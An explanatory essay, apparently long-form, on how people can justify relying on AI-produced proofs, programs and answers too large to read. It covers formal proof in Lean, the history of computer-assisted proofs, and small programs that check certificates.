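# When humans should accept AI results that no one can check by hand

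## What it means to check a result, and why some cannot be checked by hand

Checking a mathematical result by hand means reading its proof, the argument that leads to it from facts mathematicians already accept, and confirming that each step follows from the ones before. Mathematicians accepted results this way for most of their history, and programmers and scientists review one another's work in a similar but less strict way. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce proofs, programs and research too long for any person to read, so people who want to use them need other grounds for accepting them. Mathematicians have had this problem since 1976, when a proof of the four colour theorem (any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ) relied on a computer calculation that nobody could repeat by hand.

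Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is easy to check by hand. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, so the result must have one that is missing from the list. No finite list therefore contains all the primes. A careful reader can check every step in a few minutes and take almost nothing on trust.

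On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) puts the proof at 17 million lines of code. A reader who spent one minute on each line, eight hours a day with no days off, would need 97 years to finish it.

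### Truth, justification and understanding

People who ask whether such a result is "correct" may be asking whether it is true, whether someone is justified in relying on it, or whether someone understands it. A claim is true if it holds, whatever anyone thinks of it. A person is justified in relying on it if she has good enough reason to do so. She understands it if she grasps why it holds, which lets a mathematician, for example, explain it to a student or reuse the idea on another problem.

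A result can be true without being justified, and a person can be justified in relying on a result that is false or that they don't understand. A lucky guess is true, but the guesser has no justification for it. Someone whose calculator has a rare, unknown fault may be justified in relying on a wrong answer. Most people who use the formula for the volume of a sphere are justified in relying on it without knowing why it works.

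Much of the argument over the Riemann proof is easier to follow if the three are kept separate. On 21 November the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library declared full confidence that the proof was right. The same day, the Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the announcement put technical validity ahead of accountability, clarity and understanding, and that no human could claim to understand the document or answer for it. That objection would hold even if every line were right. The association also disputed the justification, arguing that no mathematician could confirm the proof "with full certainty", but ordinary published proofs do not meet that standard either.

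People can check that a result is valid and also work to understand it. Claude had also produced a more modest result connected with the Riemann hypothesis and, Anthropic reported, wrote it up as a paper. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another mathematician at Anthropic, studied the work to understand what was new in it, while another employee worked with Claude on a version that a computer could check.

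### Finding an answer and checking it

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes. Someone looking for them by dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, would need 23 divisions to reach the first factor, 83. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

With larger numbers the gap becomes enormous. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two prime factors of a 270-digit number that he factored with Claude that September. Each factor has 135 digits, so trying the primes in turn is hopeless because there are more than 10^132 of them. Much better methods exist, but they still take a lot of computing. Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one GPU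 would do in 30 years. An earlier record, for a 250-digit number, took the equivalent of 2,700 years on one processor core, according to UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*.

A reader with pencil and paper can test Weis's answer in part. The factors end in 919 and 489. Since 919 × 489 = 449,391, their product has to end in 391, and the 270-digit number does. A second test, called casting out nines, uses the remainder left when the sum of a number's digits is divided by 9. The digits of the factors add up to 638 and 623, which leave remainders of 8 and 2. The product of those remainders is 16, which leaves 7, so the 270-digit number should also leave 7. Its digits add up to 1,222, which does leave 7. A wrong number picked at random would pass both tests about once in 9,000 tries.

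Multiplying the two factors in full shows whether their product is the original number. Doing this by hand takes 18,225 single-digit multiplications, which is tedious but possible, and a computer does it in a tiny fraction of a second. The claim that both factors are prime needs a separate check, for which fast tests exist. None of this requires knowing how the factoring software works or trusting Claude.

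Nobody has proved that factoring has to be this hard, but RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on that difficulty. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and an attacker would have to recover the primes from the product (Newsroom America, *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears*, 2026). A large enough quantum computer could do that quickly, but nobody has built one. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, another AI company, jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms, and no fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer is publicly known.

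Many claims cannot be confirmed by a single multiplication. "There are infinitely many primes" and "this program never crashes" both cover infinitely many cases. A proof settles all the cases at once in a finite text, and here too, checking is usually easier than finding. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for more than 160 years when Alpöge released his proof. About a day later, volunteers had run it through several checking programs, which they could do because of the form in which he released it.

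### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

A proof in a journal is prose with symbols in it. It skips steps that the expected reader can fill in, and it relies on earlier papers. A formal proof skips nothing: it is a proof written out so completely, in a fixed logical language, that a program can check every step. Proof assistants are the software in which people write and check formal proofs, and Lean is the one that mathematicians use most. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces Lean to programmers with about the smallest theorem possible:

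```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The first line names the theorem `two_eq_two`. The formal statement, between the colon and the `:=`, is the exact claim that the proof has to establish, in this case that 2 equals 2. The proof comes after `by` and is a single instruction, `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", which proves an equation when both sides are the same after Lean unfolds their definitions. The same instruction proves 3 + 3 = 6, because both sides unfold to the number six steps up from zero. If the statement is changed to 2 = 3, `rfl` fails with an error.

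Instructions such as `rfl` are a convenience for the author. Lean uses them to build the complete formal proof, then passes that proof to its kernel, a small core program that checks each step against the rules of the logic. This greatly reduces what a user has to trust. If the kernel is sound, it rejects a faulty proof even when the code behind an instruction contains mistakes, or when the person or AI system that chose the instruction is careless, hostile or unaware of what it does.

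Abramov shows two ways to get a worthless theorem through Lean anyway. One is the word `sorry`, a placeholder for a proof to be written later, which can stand in for a proof of anything, even 2 = 3. The other is to add an axiom, a statement that Lean takes as given. With 2 = 3 as an axiom, one can prove that 2 + 2 = 6, because replacing every 2 with a 3 leaves 3 + 3 = 6, which `rfl` proves. No error appears, and the kernel has made no mistake, since 2 + 2 = 6 does follow from 2 = 3. Anyone relying on a Lean proof therefore needs to know which axioms it uses. They also need to know that the formal statement matches the claim they had in mind. Only people can judge this, because the kernel just confirms that the proof establishes the statement.

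Writing formal proofs used to be so slow that few mathematicians bothered. Autoformalisation, the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into a formal language, has changed that. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops the formal language Lean, described the idea in the magazine Asterisk. In 2020 Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, proposed training one translator to turn mathematical text into code and another to turn the code back into English, then comparing the result with the original. AlphaProof, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, learned partly from machine translations into Lean. Some of these translations were valid proofs of something other than the intended statement. This did little harm in training, where any valid proof is a useful example, but it would mislead someone who wanted a proof of the intended theorem.

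Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected that formalising it would take years. Anthropic reported that in 2026 dozens of copies of Claude did it in 11 days, proving 30,300 smaller theorems and using 29,500 of them in the final proof. The result is 13 million lines of Lean, or roughly 100,000 lines for each of the 129 pages in Wiles's proof. The formal version is longer partly because it includes trivial steps that Wiles could leave out, and partly because he could cite centuries of published mathematics, of which people had formalised only a tiny fraction.

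### How much people checked before

Nobody has ever practised complete human checking, so it is an unfair standard for judging these methods. A journal editor sends a paper to a few referees, usually unpaid, who tend to concentrate on the steps that look doubtful and take much of the rest on trust. Wiles's proof got far more attention than most, and even so, verifying it took months, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. A serious gap in the version he announced in June 1993 came to light during refereeing, and he needed until September 1994, with help from Richard Taylor, to get round it. A single tired referee could miss such a gap in a routine paper.

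Non-experts take the experts' word. *Epistemic Dependence*, a 1985 paper by the philosopher John Hardwig, asks whether that can be rational. In its example, A has evidence for a claim, while B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. B has not done the inquiry, may lack the ability to do it, cannot judge A's evidence and might not even understand it. Hardwig argued that B's belief is still rationally justified, because otherwise most of what people believe in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

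Hardwig went further, arguing that a layperson who insists on thinking everything through alone will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so rationality sometimes requires a person not to think for herself. If layperson B asks another expert, C, whether A is any good, she only adds a link to the chain, because she is now trusting C's judgement of A. Hardwig held that the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

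Hardwig's most disputed thesis is that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows what he is talking about, not evidence for the claim itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) objects that scientists depend on one another much as laypeople depend on scientists. If an expert's report is never evidence, then many experts have no evidence for much of what they assert, and the chain of dependence may not end with someone who has evidence, as Hardwig needs it to. Almassi proposed dropping the "no evidence" thesis and keeping the rest, which seems the better position.

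The disagreement matters more when the chain ends in a program. Nobody has followed all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but people have good reason to think that the checking programs work and that those programs accepted the proof. On Hardwig's strict definition, no human then has evidence for the theorem. If a reliable report can count as evidence, a well-tested kernel can provide some, but it cannot provide understanding. Shevchenko (2024), in *On epistemic dependence*, sees a gap between knowledge and understanding as one of the drawbacks of uncritically accepting dependence on experts.

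### What to check in place of the whole

AI output of this size includes proofs, code, and research or argument. Proofs are the easiest to check, because a kernel can verify a formal proof far longer than anyone could read, and people then need to examine only the formal statement and the axioms. For code, the equivalent of the formal statement is a specification, a precise description of what the program should do, but most programs have never had a complete one. Research and argument are harder still. No kernel can check whether an experiment measured the right thing, and an argument about the safety of a new technology, for example, rests on premises and judgements that may have no agreed formal version. In each case someone has to decide what to check in place of the whole, and how far passing that check would justify relying on the rest.

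## How mathematicians came to accept proofs too long to read

Mathematicians have accepted three famous results without anyone reading the whole proof. The proofs of the four colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced in 1976, and the Kepler conjecture, which Thomas Hales announced in 1998, rely partly on long computer calculations. People wrote all of the third proof, the classification of finite simple groups, but it fills about 15,000 pages. Most experts believed each result years before anyone had checked every step. Formal proofs came 29 years after the announcement for the four colour theorem, 16 years after for the Kepler conjecture and 43 years after for the classification. By then, other kinds of checking had settled many of the doubts.

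### The four colour theorem: what the computer checked

Alfred Kempe, an English barrister, published a proof of the four colour theorem in 1879, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood showed that it was wrong. Much of the proof was still useful, and Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces how later mathematicians built the 1976 proof on Kempe's ideas.

Kempe argued by contradiction. If any map needs five colours, there must be a smallest such map, and every map with fewer countries needs only four. He needed to consider only maps in which exactly three countries meet at each corner, and a formula of Euler's implies that such a map has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours. If this country has three neighbours, the map without it can be coloured with four colours. The neighbours use at most three of them, so a fourth is free for the country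 when it is put back, which contradicts the assumption that the map needs five. Four neighbours may use all four colours, but Kempe showed that swapping two colours in part of the map frees one of them. For five neighbours he made two swaps at once, and Heawood found that one swap can stop the other from working.

Mathematicians repaired the argument by looking at groups of adjoining countries, called configurations, instead of single countries. A configuration is reducible if any four-colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to it, after swapping some colours where necessary. A reducible configuration therefore cannot occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because a smallest map that needs five colours would have to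 contain one of them, which is impossible.

Mathematicians test whether a configuration is reducible by checking every colouring of the ring of countries around it. In 1913 George Birkhoff did this for a group of four five-sided countries inside a ring of six. The ring has 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen extend directly to the countries inside, and the other fifteen do so after colour swaps. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colourings, which is why Appel and Haken needed a computer.

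Showing that a set is unavoidable takes a different method, discharging, invented by the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch. Each country starts with a charge of 6 minus its number of sides, so a five-sided country gets 1, a six-sided one 0 and a seven-sided one −1. By Euler's formula, the charges on every map of this kind add up to 12. Fixed rules then move charge between countries. For example, each five-sided country might pass a fifth of a unit to each neighbour with seven or more sides. The total is still 12, so some country must end up with a positive charge. If every neighbourhood that can leave a country with a positive charge contains a configuration from the set, the set is unavoidable.

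Appel and Haken needed 487 discharging rules. They did this part by hand, investigating about 10,000 neighbourhoods. The computers tested about 2,000 configurations for reducibility and ran for about 1,200 hours. Appel and Haken estimated that one person working 40 hours a week would have needed about five years to check the output for a single difficult configuration.

### Errors, repairs and doubts

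Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month checking 700 pages of working for the four-color theorem and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself, and repairing the rest took five days. Haken saw this as evidence that the proof was stable. If a configuration turned out not to be reducible, he and Appel could replace it with others, as they had already done whenever a test ran over a time limit. He couldn't replace difficult cases this way in his earlier work on the Poincaré conjecture. He had reduced that problem to 200 cases and dealt with 198, but the remaining two left it unproved.

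Haken's argument works well for isolated slips, but it does not cover a mistake in the reasoning, such as Kempe's, or a fault that makes the program approve many bad configurations. Haken had seen a proof fail because of one wrong entry in a list. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed a computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the whole theorem would follow if one particular configuration passed the reducibility test. Heesch recognised it as one he had listed as passing. Shimamoto asked for a recheck anyway, and a 26-hour computer run showed that it failed.

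The *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* sent the computer part of the four-color proof to Frank Allaire, who had been close to a proof of his own, and the discharging part to Jean Mayer in France. Appel spent much of a sabbatical going through the details with Mayer. The paper appeared in December 1977 with 450 pages of microfiche and a list of 1,482 configurations, down from an earlier 1,936.

Few mathematicians were pleased with Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. Haken's lecture in Toronto in August 1976 drew polite applause, and some in the audience seemed to hope for an error in the print-outs. One head of department refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. Ian Stewart, a mathematician and popular writer, complained that the proof did not explain why the theorem is true and made it look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". Philosophers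 argued about whether it counted as a proof.

Appel and Haken acknowledged in 1986 that hardly anyone had read their proof of the four-colour theorem in detail. According to Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998), the most thorough outside check was by Ulrich Schmidt, who got through about 40% of the discharging part in the year he had for his master's thesis. Schmidt found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct, and this probably started the rumours that the proof had collapsed. Appel and Haken answered the rumours in an article, and in 1989 they published a book that corrected all the errors known to them.

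### A simpler proof and separately written programs

In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas set out to convince themselves that the four-colour theorem was true. In *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1994), they conceded that using a computer might be a necessary evil. They were more disturbed that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of the part of the existing proof that people were supposed to check by hand.

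Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas gave up on reading Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem after about a week. They spent a year constructing their own, which they published in 1997. It follows the same plan but uses 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They also wrote out the discharging argument in a formal language, in about 13,000 lines. Each line is simple enough for a person to check, but checking them all by hand would take months, while a computer can do it in minutes.

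Thomas told readers they could check the computer part by studying the published programs or by writing their own. His student Tom Fowler verified the reducibility part, and another student, Christopher Carl Heckman, wrote a new version of the discharging part in a different programming language. Gašper Fijavž, a student of the mathematician Bojan Mohar, confirmed both parts with separate programs he wrote himself. Appel and Haken's discharging argument was so complicated that nobody had done anything similar for it. The simplification was useful partly because it made it practical to write independent programs.

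Running the original programs again would have been much weaker evidence. Gonthier pointed out in *Formal Proof* (2008) that most "computer" errors are programmers' errors, which recur on every run. Thomas admitted that his team had not proved their compiler or hardware correct, but he argued that a machine fault was far less likely to give the same wrong answer on every computer and operating system than a person was to make an error in checking that many cases. This argument is convincing for hardware but applies less to mistakes in the mathematics behind the programs. Someone writing a new program from the same paper could copy those mistakes.

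Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* credits the new proof and the 1989 book with clearing up most doubts about the theorem. By that account, general acceptance came about 20 years after the announcement and several years before a formal proof.

### Gonthier's formal proof

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, suggested in a draft *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) that the proof should make more use of computers. He wanted a single run of a program, together with a proof that the theorem is true if the program outputs yes. A proof-checking program could then check that second proof.

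Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, began working along these lines in 2000 with the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. He started by proving part of the 1997 code correct, but the specification he had checked it against might itself have been wrong. He therefore formalised the entire theorem, including the mathematics that connects the code to maps, and finished in 2005.

The reducibility part of the four-color proof shows how a formal proof can contain a huge calculation. Gonthier wrote a program inside Coq that tests whether a configuration is reducible, and proved that any configuration that passes is reducible. For each configuration, the formal proof then applies this result and runs the program. One of these proofs covers 20 million cases in a few lines of text. A bug in the program could not lead to a false conclusion, because the proof of its correctness would have failed.

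The formal proof has about 60,000 lines. To understand what it proves, a reader needs to study only the definitions of maps and colourings and the axioms for the real numbers, which take up at most a few hundred lines. The correctness of the rest depends on Coq, the computer and other general-purpose software. People use these for many other jobs, so their faults have many chances to be found, whereas a program written for a single theorem may run only a few times.

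Doubters now had little reason to question whether the theorem was true, but people who wanted to know why it was true still had no explanation. In *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), the computer scientist Richard Lipton still asked whether there was a proof that people could check. A proof without a computer would need new ideas, because every unavoidable set of reducible configurations includes some with rings of at least 12 countries, and even a ring of 12 has 22,144 colourings.

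### The Kepler conjecture: referees who could not finish

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of which was by his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. Hales had reduced the problem to a finite but very large calculation, which included a list of several thousand possible arrangements around a sphere and about 100,000 optimisation problems.

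The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious mathematics journals, gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees. After four years the referees were exhausted, and their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and another journal published the full proof the following year.

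The referees reached the 99% figure by judgement, as there was no set of similar proofs from which to calculate it. That would be more than enough certainty for most decisions, but mathematicians build long chains of results that depend on one another. If a theorem depended on 100 results, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 37%.

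In 2003 Hales started Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. He reorganised his original argument to make it easier to formalise. He and his collaborators finished the formal proof in August 2014 and published it in 2017. Hales reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that the project took about 20 work-years and that the proof contains about 500,000 lines of proof scripts.

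Flyspeck directly addressed the part that the referees had been unable to check. Three of its contributors, Tobias Nipkow, Gertrud Bauer and Paula Schultz, wrote a new program to generate the list of possible arrangements and proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that the program misses none. They confirmed that Hales's list was complete and cut it from 5,128 entries to 2,771. Most of the remaining work was in another proof assistant, HOL Light, so people also had to check that the result proved in Isabelle was the one the HOL Light proof assumed.

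Most doubters had accepted the four colour theorem before anyone formalised it, because other people had simplified and reprogrammed the proof. In the 1990s and 2000s, nobody did the same for the whole of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, so the later formal proof supplied the missing check. Experts had long believed the conjecture, though, and the *Annals* had published Hales's proof without certifying the calculations.

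### The classification of finite simple groups

A human proof can also be too long to read, and one example is the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing two of these rotations in a row has the same effect as a single member of the collection, and each can be undone by a member of the collection. Finite groups break down into simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen families "of Lie type" and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 elements.

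Finding the finite simple groups was difficult, but proving that the list was complete took most of the effort. About 100 mathematicians wrote more than 500 articles totaling some 15,000 pages, although Scientific American reported in 2015 that some people put the total closer to 10,000. No one person checked all of this. Specialists vouched for the parts they knew and relied on colleagues for the rest. In *Big mathematics*, a history of the project, Remmert and Waldecker treat it as a chance to study how trust and consensus work in mathematics.

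Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but the proof for one class, the quasithin groups, depended on a long manuscript that Geoffrey Mason had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with two volumes totalling 1,221 pages. In Hardwig's terms, a chain of trust should end with someone who has the evidence, but for 21 years this one ended with an unfinished manuscript. Other mathematicians kept using the classification in the meantime.

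After 2004 most specialists considered the theorem proved. Some still worried that the proof was scattered over hundreds of papers, and they tried to simplify it. Aschbacher, Smith, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon wrote a 350-page overview. Lyons and Solomon also worked on rewriting the whole proof, a project they had begun with Gorenstein. Rachel Thomas reported in *Rewriting the enormous theorem* that the group was only part of the way through.

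### What the formal proof of the classification found

Formalising the whole classification of finite simple groups looked out of reach until 2026. One early part, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had taken 15 people six years to formalise. On 3 September, 韩 (2026) reported in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that a team based at Tsinghua University had used AI to formalise that theorem and three others in seven months, producing about 994,000 lines of code. One of the researchers said a complete formal proof was still a very long way off.

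Less than eight weeks later, on 26 October, the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the full classification of finite simple groups. Its paper *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. The proof has 43.1 million lines, more than 80 times as many as Flyspeck. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, list 715 papers and books in the project. They followed the original proof rather than the unfinished rewriting, so their work was also a close reading of the old papers.

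Most of the errors found were minor: misprints, wrong table entries, and conditions missing from statements. Axiom counted 34 places where the formal proof had to depart notably from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that the list is complete.

The unbalanced group theorem classifies the finite groups that are "unbalanced", a term Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. An involution is an element that has no effect when applied twice, such as turning a cube through 180 degrees. Its centraliser consists of the elements that give the same result whether one applies them before or after it. The core of a finite group is its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. (A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, and the normal ones are those by which one can "divide" the group.) A group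 is unbalanced if, for some involution, the core of the centraliser is not contained in the core of the whole group.

John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem depended on a false assertion. One counterexample is PSL₂(49), a group with only 58,800 elements, according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. Axiom worked with Lyons and Solomon on the repair, which relies on a new theorem, "Preservation of simple tops", that builds on Solomon's 1976 work. Both the Unbalanced Group Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups turned out to be true.

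Kempe's error lasted 11 years and this one lasted 40, even though far more was at stake for the mathematicians who relied on the classification, so expert readers can miss a false step for decades. They were still right about the theorem, as in the other two cases, so their confidence in the results was better founded than their confidence in every detail of the proofs. This is only weak evidence about long proofs in general, because mathematicians had studied these three problems for years from many directions and had good independent reasons to expect the answers they got. That may not be true of a result that an AI system produces in a week.

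The Lean proof of the classification has had far less outside scrutiny than Gonthier's proof or Flyspeck. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, accepts that such code is an important signal but warns that AI-generated code needs some tests first. One test is whether the definitions in the formal statement describe the groups that mathematicians have in mind. The classification does have one advantage over a proof that only an AI system has worked through, because Lyons and Solomon had spent their careers on the human version and could help replace a step when it failed.

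## Results that come with a certificate a small program can check

Experts trusted the proof of the classification partly because they knew the people who had written it. That reason for trust is missing when an answer comes from an AI system or an unfamiliar program. A user can instead ask for a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simpler program confirm the answer without repeating the work that found it. If the certificate passes, the user can rely on the answer even if the system that produced it is faulty or dishonest.

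*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys methods that produce a certificate with every answer. One of them finds the largest whole number that divides two others. Suppose a program reports 97 for the numbers 8,051 and 8,633. A checker can confirm with two divisions that 97 divides both, but this doesn't rule out a larger common divisor. The certifying version of the program also outputs 14 and −15, which satisfy 14 × 8,633 − 15 × 8,051 = 97. Any number that divides both 8,051 and 8,633 must divide the left side of this equation, so it divides 97 and cannot be larger.

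A programming mistake persuaded Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who co-wrote the survey, that programs should justify their answers. In 1991 LEDA, their library of algorithms, gained a program that decides whether a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent them a drawing that had no crossings, of a network the program had said couldn't be drawn that way. The algorithm was correct and well known, but the code contained a bug that took them some days to find.

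The program had always supplied a drawing plan with a yes but nothing with a no. Mehlhorn and Näher changed it so that a no comes with a part of the network that has one of two forbidden shapes. One shape is five points all joined to one another, and the other is two sets of three points with every point in one set joined to every point in the other. A short argument shows that neither can be drawn without crossings. It is much harder to prove that every network that can't be drawn without crossings contains one of these shapes, but users can check a particular no without knowing that theorem. The first certifying version was much slower than the original, and it took some time to develop one as fast as the original.

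### A contradiction checked by hand

A "no" answer is harder to certify when it rules out an enormous number of possibilities. SAT solvers often have to do this. These programs take a list of clauses such as "a or not b", where each letter is either true or false, and look for values that make every clause true. Anyone can check a solution by going through the clauses, but a report that no solution exists gives the user nothing to inspect. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found that clasp and z3, two solvers used in security analysis, had wrongly reported that no solution existed.

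The first four lines below are clauses that cannot all be true, and the last two are a proof of this. Philipp uses this proof to explain how such certificates work.

```
1   a or b
2   a or not b
3   not a or b
4   not a or not b
5   a                  from 1, 2
6   (empty clause)     from 5, 3, 4
```

To check line 5, the checker assumes the opposite, that a is false. Line 1 can then be true only if b is true. But that makes line 2 false, because neither "a" nor "not b" holds. The assumption was wrong, so a must be true, and the checker adds line 5 to the list.

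Line 6 is a clause with nothing in it. A clause is true when at least one of its parts is true, so an empty clause is always false, and deriving one shows that the original clauses contradict each other. To check line 6, the checker starts with line 5, which makes a true. Line 3 then requires b to be true, which makes line 4 false.

With two letters, it would be just as easy to try all four combinations of true and false, but 100 letters have more than 10^30 combinations. The checker would still work through a proof in the same way. The numbers after "from" are hints that list the clauses to use, in order, so the checker never has to search. If a hint is wrong, the step fails and the checker rejects the proof. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) gives a complete checker for proofs of this kind in 25 lines of Python code.

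### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. The best earlier result was a division of the numbers up to 7,664. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that a division exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825, so the answer to Graham's question is no.

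They turned the question into clauses by giving each number a variable that is true if the number is in group one and false if it is in group two. Each triple needs two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, the clause "x₃ or x₄ or x₅" prevents all three from being in group two, and "not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅" prevents all three from being in group one. The program that writes the clauses has 19 lines, so a person can check it.

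A computer can check a division of the numbers up to 7,824 in a second. The claim about 7,825 is much harder to check, because it covers more than 10^2,355 possible divisions. Part of the reason the claim is true is simple. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 would complete a triple in whichever group it joined. A reader can confirm the two equations with a calculator, but only the computer calculation shows that the four numbers are always split this way.

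Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases, each of which assigns some of the numbers to groups. Solving them took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 processor cores. The solver wrote a proof for each case, and a checker went through all the proofs in about 16,000 hours. They also needed a proof that the cases cover every possibility, and another that their initial simplifications were valid. One simplification was to put 2,520 in group one, which loses nothing because the two groups are interchangeable.

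The proofs filled almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes after compression. Heule and colleagues decided this was too much to share, so they published a 68-gigabyte description of the cases instead. Anyone with about 13,000 hours of processor time could use it to regenerate the proofs and then check them. Szeider (2026) reports in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* that the link to that file was dead by August 2026.

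Checking this result took nearly half as long as finding it, a far smaller gap than with Weis's factors. A certificate can therefore be enormous and slow to check, as long as the checker is small. Most computer scientists believe, with good reason but no proof, that some sets of contradictory clauses have no short certificate of any kind, so large certificates are sometimes unavoidable.

### Proving the checker correct

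The proofs from 2016 were in a format called DRAT, which has no hints about which clauses justify each step. The checker, drat-trim, had to search for those clauses, which made it complicated. Nobody had proved it correct, and Philipp later found an error that could let it accept a false proof.

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues moved the search out of the checker. An untrusted program first works through the proof and adds the hints, and the checker only has to follow them. On 280 test problems, their checker took 14 minutes, not counting the time needed to add the hints, while drat-trim took 30 hours.

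The new checker was simple enough that they could write a version in Coq, the proof assistant Gonthier had used, and prove it correct. They proved that for any list of clauses and any certificate, if the checker accepts, the clauses cannot all be true. A corrupted or deliberately falsified certificate can therefore make the checker reject a correct answer but not accept a wrong one. They regenerated the proofs for the Pythagorean triples problem with the hints added, which increased the proofs' size from 175 to 389 terabytes. The verified checker accepted all million cases after about seven years of processor time, compared with less than two for the original check.

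Their format could not express the step that put 2,520 in group one. This step does not follow from the clauses, but it is safe because it cannot turn a solvable problem into an unsolvable one. The LRAT format has hints for steps like this too. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) describes an LRAT checker that its developers proved correct in another proof assistant, ACL2.

Szeider has since built a tool that turns LRAT certificates into Lean theorems. It checks each certificate while the solver is still writing it, so nobody has to store the whole certificate. One of the theorems is that however the numbers from 1 to 312 are coloured red or blue, there will be three equally spaced red numbers or eighteen equally spaced blue ones. The certificates came to 25.9 terabytes, and Szeider kept none of them. He also damaged certificates and the checker's saved data in 13 ways, and the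 damaged data failed the check every time. The theorems depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. An existing tool that replays every step in the kernel ran out of memory on a certificate of only 63 megabytes.

A valid certificate proves only that the clauses in it contradict each other, and those may not be the clauses the user intended. Philipp found a solver whose proofs were valid but refuted a different problem from the one in its input. Even when the clauses match the input, whoever translated the original question into clauses may have made a mistake. Szeider addresses this by also writing the translation in Lean and proving it correct, so that people need to check only the formal statement.

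### Freivalds's test

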